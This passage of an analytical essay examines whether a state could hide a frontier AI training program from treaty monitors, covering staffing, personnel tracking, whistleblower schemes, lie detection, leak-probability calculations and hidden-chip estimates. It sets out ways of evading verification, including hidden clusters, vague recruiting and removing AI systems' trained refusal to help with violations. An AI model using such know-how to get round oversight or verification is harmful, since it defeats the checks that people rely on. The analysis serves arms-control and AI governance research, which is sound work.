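The ten laboratories are the ones in Tech Buzz China's atlas, which leaves out Huawei, Baidu and China Telecom. Including them would raise the total. The 25 percent for experience gives about 105 people per laboratory, which may be too high. 雷峰网 reports that when Wu Yonghui took over Seed's basic research in 2025, he spoke individually with more than 100 core researchers, and Seed is probably the largest of the ten.

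The weakest assumption is the share of experienced staff who are unlisted. It has to be below the 58 percent for Seed as a whole, because experienced people are better known than their colleagues. If a quarter of Seed's experienced staff are unlisted, about 70 percent of the others must be, which seems plausible for a young team spread over many subjects.

On these assumptions, China has about 125 suitable people. That is more than the 25 experienced people in the low staffing estimate and the 50 in the middle one, but fewer than the 150 in the high one. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

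| Change | People left | Largest program they could staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 125 | Middle |
| The other nine laboratories average 180 people | 78 | Middle |
| 10% are experienced | 50 | Middle, with nobody to spare |
| 50% are experienced | 250 | High |
| 10% are unlisted | 50 | Middle, with nobody to spare |
| 58% are unlisted | 290 | High |
| 20% are available | 50 | Middle, with nobody to spare |
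| 80% are available | 200 | High |

No single change rules out the middle program, but several together would. Using all the lower values at once leaves only five people, too few for even the low program, while using all the higher values leaves about 930. Lowering the share who are nationals from 95 to 90 percent removes only seven people.

The mix of skills within the total of 125 is also a problem. The unlisted people are probably mostly cluster and data engineers, because people can gain experience in those jobs without publishing. Pretraining specialists are scarcer, and most work in small teams whose members' names appear in reports or in the press. China could therefore probably find 50 experienced people whom foreigners have not listed, but it might not find a dozen among them whom it could trust to design and rescue a very large run.

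The jobs for inexperienced staff are much easier to fill. Tech Buzz China counts about 605 people who earned AI doctorates in China in 2025, nearly eight times as many as in 2015, and finds that about 79 percent of such graduates stay in China. That is roughly 480 people a year, compared with 150 inexperienced staff in the middle program and 850 in the high one. Many of these graduates have published research papers, but a foreign observer could not tell from the papers which of them had gone to work on a secret model.

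### A separate team of unknown people

If a state staffed a covert program with a separate team of new graduates and engineers who are not on any watch list, monitoring personnel would reveal very little, because nobody being watched would have moved. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined intelligence community would notice a large effort with many researchers and AI chips but might miss a small one.

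Such a team's weakness would be its inexperience. According to 雷峰网, even Seed, with about 1,000 staff and a leader from Google, had unstable training in the second half of 2025 as its models grew, and several of its teams took about three months to fix it. A team of beginners would face similar problems with fewer people who had seen them before.

Distillation from stronger models probably wouldn't solve this. Zhu, who was defending company policy, said Seed had rejected it partly because the added data makes it hard to tell how good the team's own pretraining is.

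If monitors see that no known expert has moved, they have good evidence against a program that depends on known experts, but very weak evidence against one staffed by people they were never tracking.

### Known experts moved from their posts

If the state moved known pretraining specialists to a secret site, the program would have the skills it needed, but a monitor could look for the missing people. Georgy Flerov found this kind of clue in 1942, when he noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing. AI researchers change jobs often, though, so a departure is weak evidence unless nobody can establish where the person went.

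A simple example shows how many people would have to disappear before a monitor could be confident. Suppose 100 core staff leave their jobs in a year and outsiders normally lose track of ten. By chance alone, about one year in twelve would have 15 or more unexplained cases. If a covert program took five known experts, the total would rise to about 15, which could easily be chance. If it took 25, the total would be about 35, which chance could not plausibly explain. The calculation assumes the figure of ten and that people leave independently of one another. If a company closed a team, many people would leave at once for an innocent reason.

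The specialties of missing people would help a monitor more than their number. Five missing pretraining specialists would be far more suspicious than five missing people drawn from speech, video and sales, because so few people work on pretraining.

The clue would be weakest just after an agreement took effect. A halt to frontier training would end many people's jobs at once, and hundreds of experts would move to other work or leave the field. If 1,000 moved and outsiders lost track of a tenth, there would be 100 unexplained cases, and another 25 would be much harder to pick out. The draft treaty's checks on former researchers would help, as would its plan for governments to build relationships with researchers in fields close to the banned ones. Both measures would work better if they began before the halt, while the experts were still in their old jobs.

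### Hidden work inside a known company

A state could also have a company do the secret work with its own staff in its own offices. No engineers would go missing, because they would all keep their titles and public profiles. The company would go on releasing ordinary products. Foreign observers might know every person on the project by name without knowing that the project existed. Personnel monitoring mainly aims to produce a complete list of experts, and that list would be of little use in this case.

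Outsiders already cannot see all the work at well-known companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than any they sell. The public had seen only some of the results, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased version of Claude. Some insiders want the companies to use their strongest models only internally, which would make it even harder for outsiders to judge how far the work had gone.

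The case shows that there can be a large gap between what a famous company has and what outsiders can measure, even when all its staff are still in their usual jobs. This is not a covert program, though, because the companies are not hiding the models on a government's behalf.

Chinese experts face the same difficulty in judging American companies. *国产大模型的黄仁勋变量* (李炤锋, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu, a leading Chinese competitor, warned a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American companies had undisclosed models and that the gap between the two countries might not have narrowed.

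Hidden work of this kind would need chips that colleagues also want. 李炤锋 interviewed a researcher at a large Chinese company who sometimes uses more than 1,000 chips at once, and another at an independent developer who can spend half a day obtaining one or two servers. At the large company, an undisclosed experiment on a few hundred chips would look normal even to close colleagues. A frontier run that took thousands of chips for months would delay other teams' work, and they would ask why, but outsiders would learn of it only if one of those people talked.

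An agreement would change the situation, because inspectors would have the most access at known companies. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that monitoring declared sites stays feasible even if the limits on computing power become very low, since inspectors could watch each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole building. Scher's further checks for declared companies include automated code review and monitoring software on work computers. Some of these still need development. For instance, an automated code reviewer would have to be hard to fool or sabotage.

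How much a monitor loses therefore depends on whether an agreement is in force. If there is none, a state that wanted to surprise its rivals could leave its experts in their existing jobs, and personnel monitoring would probably detect nothing until the company announced a model or an insider spoke. Under an agreement, inspectors could compare the work of a company's engineers with the use of its chips, but that comparison would fail if the staff used a second cluster that inspectors had not found.

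## How long could the staff keep the secret?

If a program used a cluster that inspectors had not found, and its staff were unknown abroad or still at their usual workplaces, a monitor would depend mostly on someone inside revealing it. A whistleblower reports a violation on purpose, usually to an official body. A defector leaves the country and tells a foreign government, while a recruited agent stays in the job and secretly passes on information. Others expose a program by accident, when they contradict a colleague in an interview or talk carelessly to a friend.

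Scher, who catalogued 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. They also need little preparation. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources of all kinds as highly feasible in under a year. But Scher thinks the hardest problem is a secret data center, where researchers could test ideas and AI systems could do research with nobody checking. Such a site may not need many people, which would leave fewer potential sources.

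### Whistleblowers

Scher proposes anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, large rewards for whistleblowers, and asylum for them and their families. The rewards are modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state program would produce no penalties to share, so the coalition behind an agreement would have to fund the rewards itself.

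Scher also proposes that national leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offense, even when a superior orders it. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader running a covert program could make such a declaration without meaning it, but it would still give a worried subordinate some justification for speaking.

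Baker and colleagues describe a more formal scheme inside known companies. Employees could privately read some of what their employer had told inspectors and say whether it was true. They would also regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for a state to silence someone unnoticed. Rules on what employees could discuss would protect trade secrets.

These safeguards need the host state's cooperation, as Baker and colleagues concede. A state would not invite inspectors to meet staff at an undeclared site, so those staff would have to find an outside channel on their own and trust it. Some whistleblower programs in other fields started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of them.

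### Interviews and lie detectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher would extend this right to interviews with AI researchers whose skills suit banned work. Inspectors would ask whether they had done any since the restrictions began. The researcher's own government might oversee the interview to protect them from abusive inspectors, but few would confess to a covert program in front of the government running it. Exit bans would make it harder to hold the interview abroad.

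Baker and colleagues think a group of people might struggle to tell the same lie convincingly, but they concede that interviews work only if accomplices can't lie without being caught. Better lie detection would help, and Scher favors sponsoring research on it, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend such research because governments could abuse the technology.

The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraphs for all staff, but scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher argues that even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on a covert program, with a test that catches 80 percent of liars and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people. It would flag 40 liars and 95 honest researchers, or 135 people in total. With no covert program, it would flag about 100, so inspectors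 could not be sure from the total alone that anything was wrong. They would have to investigate everyone flagged, most of whom would be innocent.

An interview or a tip can still lead to better evidence. Scher points out that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so a search may find those records. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member country, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever requested one.

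### Agents, defectors and careless talk

Intelligence agencies can work without the suspect state's cooperation. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 let each side use its own technical means of surveillance, such as satellites, and barred the other from interfering. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies because those agencies have decades of experience and governments would not want to authorize an international body to spy on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. A small country could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each would want to catch the other cheating.

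Outsiders can't easily check a national agency's claims, and human sources can be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball described mobile germ-weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States used his story to argue for war in 2003.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical spying cheap, spreads large amounts of false information, and perhaps weakens the security of electronic communications. But it notes that counterintelligence services might use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents, much as some researchers have tried to predict crime. This would matter most in a country that already watches its citizens closely.

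Careless talk is harder to plan for, and it may come too late for a monitor, who needs it to start while an AI program is still training its model. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how the US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, after using the atomic bomb. One purpose was to limit disclosures by journalists and tens of thousands of former employees by setting out what people could and could not discuss. By then the whole world knew that the bomb existed.

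### A leak calculation

In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes published a model of how long large groups can keep a secret, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, in the journal PLOS ONE. It assumes that each person has the same small chance of exposing the secret each year, whether on purpose or by accident. If the number of people stays constant, the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is

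L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here *p* is each person's yearly chance of leaking and *N* is the number of people. The chance that nobody leaks in a given year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The rest of the formula turns that yearly chance into a total over several years.

Grimes estimated *p* from three real secrets. The highest rate, 0.000245 a year (about 1 in 4,100), came from a scandal over flawed forensic evidence at the FBI. The lowest, 0.00000409 (about 1 in 244,000), came from PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance program, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.

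A program of 500 people might consist of the 200 technical staff in the middle estimate plus 300 guards, technicians and officials. At the highest leak rate, the chance that nobody leaks in a year is 0.999755^500, or 88.5 percent, so the chance of a leak is 11.5 percent. Over three years, the chance of a leak is 1 − e^(−3 × 0.115), or 29 percent. At the lowest rate, the three-year chance is 0.6 percent. The table shows the same calculation for programs of other sizes.

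| People who know | Exposed within three years, lowest rate | Exposed within three years, highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 48% |

The results differ so widely because of how Grimes counted the people who knew. Both secrets lasted about six years, but Grimes assumed that about 500 people knew of the FBI's problems and about 30,000 knew of PRISM, which makes the rate for PRISM 60 times lower. The 30,000 figure is roughly the size of the agency's whole staff, and far fewer people probably knew about the program. If only 500 had known, the two rates would be the same. The lowest rate also implies that 500 people would have an even chance of keeping a secret for 339 years, which is hard to believe. For an American program, the higher rate is the better guide.

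Grimes's model may fit other states badly. Its three cases are all American, and leakers in a country with a free press can hope for a sympathetic audience and a lawyer. The Soviet biological weapons program had about 70,000 people and ran for some 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Even at Grimes's lowest leak rate, a program of that size would have had only about a 2 percent chance of staying secret that long. The program was smaller in its early years, but the comparison still suggests that people leaked much less in a police state.

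Grimes also used only secrets that came out, so the leak rates are probably too high for secrets in general. The model assumes that people leak independently of one another, although a purge or a dangerous accident could make many of them willing to talk at once. It leaves out what outsiders might discover themselves, such as a power line to an empty field. A leak to a foreign intelligence service may never become public, so the public record probably understates how often monitors learn something.

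### Would frightened staff speak up?

People are more likely to report a project if they think it might kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that states would adopt an agreement as strict as their draft only if concern about AI were already widespread, so some of the people asked to break it would probably object. They add that a data center involves many kinds of workers, including cooling technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might notice something. Scher also expects legal penalties and social stigma to discourage most people from doing banned research.

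American companies provide some evidence that staff might talk. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their companies' strongest unreleased models are too dangerous to release, and Axios learned of those fears within the past few weeks. But those employees risked at most their jobs, much less than they would risk by exposing a state secret.

A state can also choose whom it asks. If nine in ten of the 1,090 or so technical staff at China's leading laboratories would refuse to break an agreement or would report it, the remaining 109 would still be about twice as many as the 50 experienced people in the middle program. So widespread fear would not leave a state short of staff, as long as it could tell the two groups apart. Mistakes would be dangerous, though, because anyone who refused an offer would know that something was going on. Recruiters could reduce that risk by describing the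 job only vaguely until a candidate had accepted.

Someone who fears AI may also decide that staying silent is safer. A state could tell its AI engineers that a rival was secretly doing the same work, as Soviet security officers told biologists. An engineer who believed this might see the program as protection against a worse outcome. Patriotism makes such claims easier to believe. After years of export controls and accusations of theft, many Chinese engineers might find it plausible that the United States was cheating.

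Staff may stay silent more out of fear for their relatives than because of any belief about AI. Scher's offer of asylum for families helps only if the families can leave the country, and some already need official approval to travel.

Baker and colleagues concede that a small, closely watched team makes all of this easier for the state. Such a team's weakness is that each member knows more. A state can keep bomb workers ignorant by dividing the work, but a pretraining specialist has to know how large the model is and how long the run will last. The state could still lie about whether the work was legal, for example by claiming that an agreement had a secret military exemption.

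On this evidence, a few hundred people in a closed state would more likely than not keep the secret for a year or two. In the United States it would be harder, although even at Grimes's highest leak rate, 500 people would have a better than two-thirds chance of keeping it for three years. Both judgments rest on very few cases.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The most detailed recent analysis of a covert AI program, *AI 2040: Plan A*, starts with chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026 as a sequel to its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*. In the sequel, the United States and China agree to move nearly all AI chips to data centers that both can audit, then let AI advance at a controlled pace.

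The group asked how much computing power China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. Assuming that China cheats competently and the United States enforces the deal competently, the group gives an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data were the whole world supply, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips.

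In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, writes that most chips are in data centers too big to hide, and that investigators could look for the rest using the records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. He says they could find all but 1.5 percent of the chips. That hidden share is close to the top of the group's range, so it would usually be smaller.

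The estimate covers only what China could divert "without the US getting unambiguous evidence". American intelligence might have strong suspicions well before getting such evidence. It might even have a defector's account and still be unable to convince other governments.

In one branch of the scenario, China hides chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s beneath a hydroelectric dam. That is a quarter of one percent of the world's total at the time, the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, but 50 times the size of the 10,000-chip cluster considered earlier. At half its rated speed, the hidden cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five days. It would draw about 650 megawatts, scaled up from Scher and Thiergart's figure for 100,000 H100s.

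The group still expects such a project to fail because open projects would have far more computing power. Alexander says hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage. *Rodriguez and Cox*, who summarize an interview about the plan, report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace, but this repeats the plan's own reasoning and isn't independent support.

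The scenario gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of victory, defined as both staying undetected and progressing fast enough. We can't infer from this how long the staff could keep the secret. A project might have a 50 percent chance of staying hidden and a 15 percent chance of then progressing fast enough, or the chances might be 10 percent and 75 percent. Both combinations give a 7.5 percent chance of victory, but the first is much worse for anyone relying on whistleblowers.

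One reader objected on the group's blog that China might cheat anyway, because signing the deal would slow the United States whether or not the secret project ever won. This is a good objection if getting caught has few consequences, but a weaker one if exposure ends the deal and the United States can quickly resume racing. China would then face a rival with more chips and a reason not to negotiate again.

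The group acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could greatly improve the analysis. Its figures concern chips, but a large hidden site would also need many people. If 2,000 workers spent two years building the site under the dam and all of them knew what it was for, Grimes's highest rate would give a 54 percent chance of exposure before the first chip ran. Most wouldn't know, though, and a story about repairs to the dam might satisfy them.

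Later in the scenario, the secret becomes harder to keep from the monitor. The review *plan a by ai 2040* quotes the scenario's prediction that reliable lie detection will make agreements more stable, because a government that refused to be tested would need an excuse. If that technology arrived, a leader could not safely send even one official who knew the secret to a summit. But the prediction depends on research that Baker and colleagues decline to recommend, and on leaders agreeing to take the test.

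### Fewer people to leak

Baker and colleagues argued for personnel monitoring partly because frontier models need many people. They counted 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and noted that data-center crews and suppliers might also report a violation. AI systems are already reducing the number of people needed. At Grimes's highest rate, the chance of exposure over three years would be about 1.5 percent for a team of 20, 4 percent for 60 and 48 percent for 1,000.

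If AI systems did all the research, a covert program would need only chips, and Scher adds that the systems would be easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Scher sees one advantage for monitors, since intensive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. This advantage applies only to systems running on chips the inspectors can see.

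Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know what the state intended, and one of them might reveal it. The protection is weak, because a few trusted engineers could probably remove the training.

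The remaining staff would mostly be managers, guards and technicians. As Koopmanschap and Barten note, smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so better algorithms would help a cheating state by reducing both the chips and the staff it needs. The technicians who kept the power and cooling running would not need to know what the chips were computing, and might be able to report only that the site existed. Under MIRI's draft treaty, that report would be enough to justify an inspection, since any cluster larger than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility is a violation.
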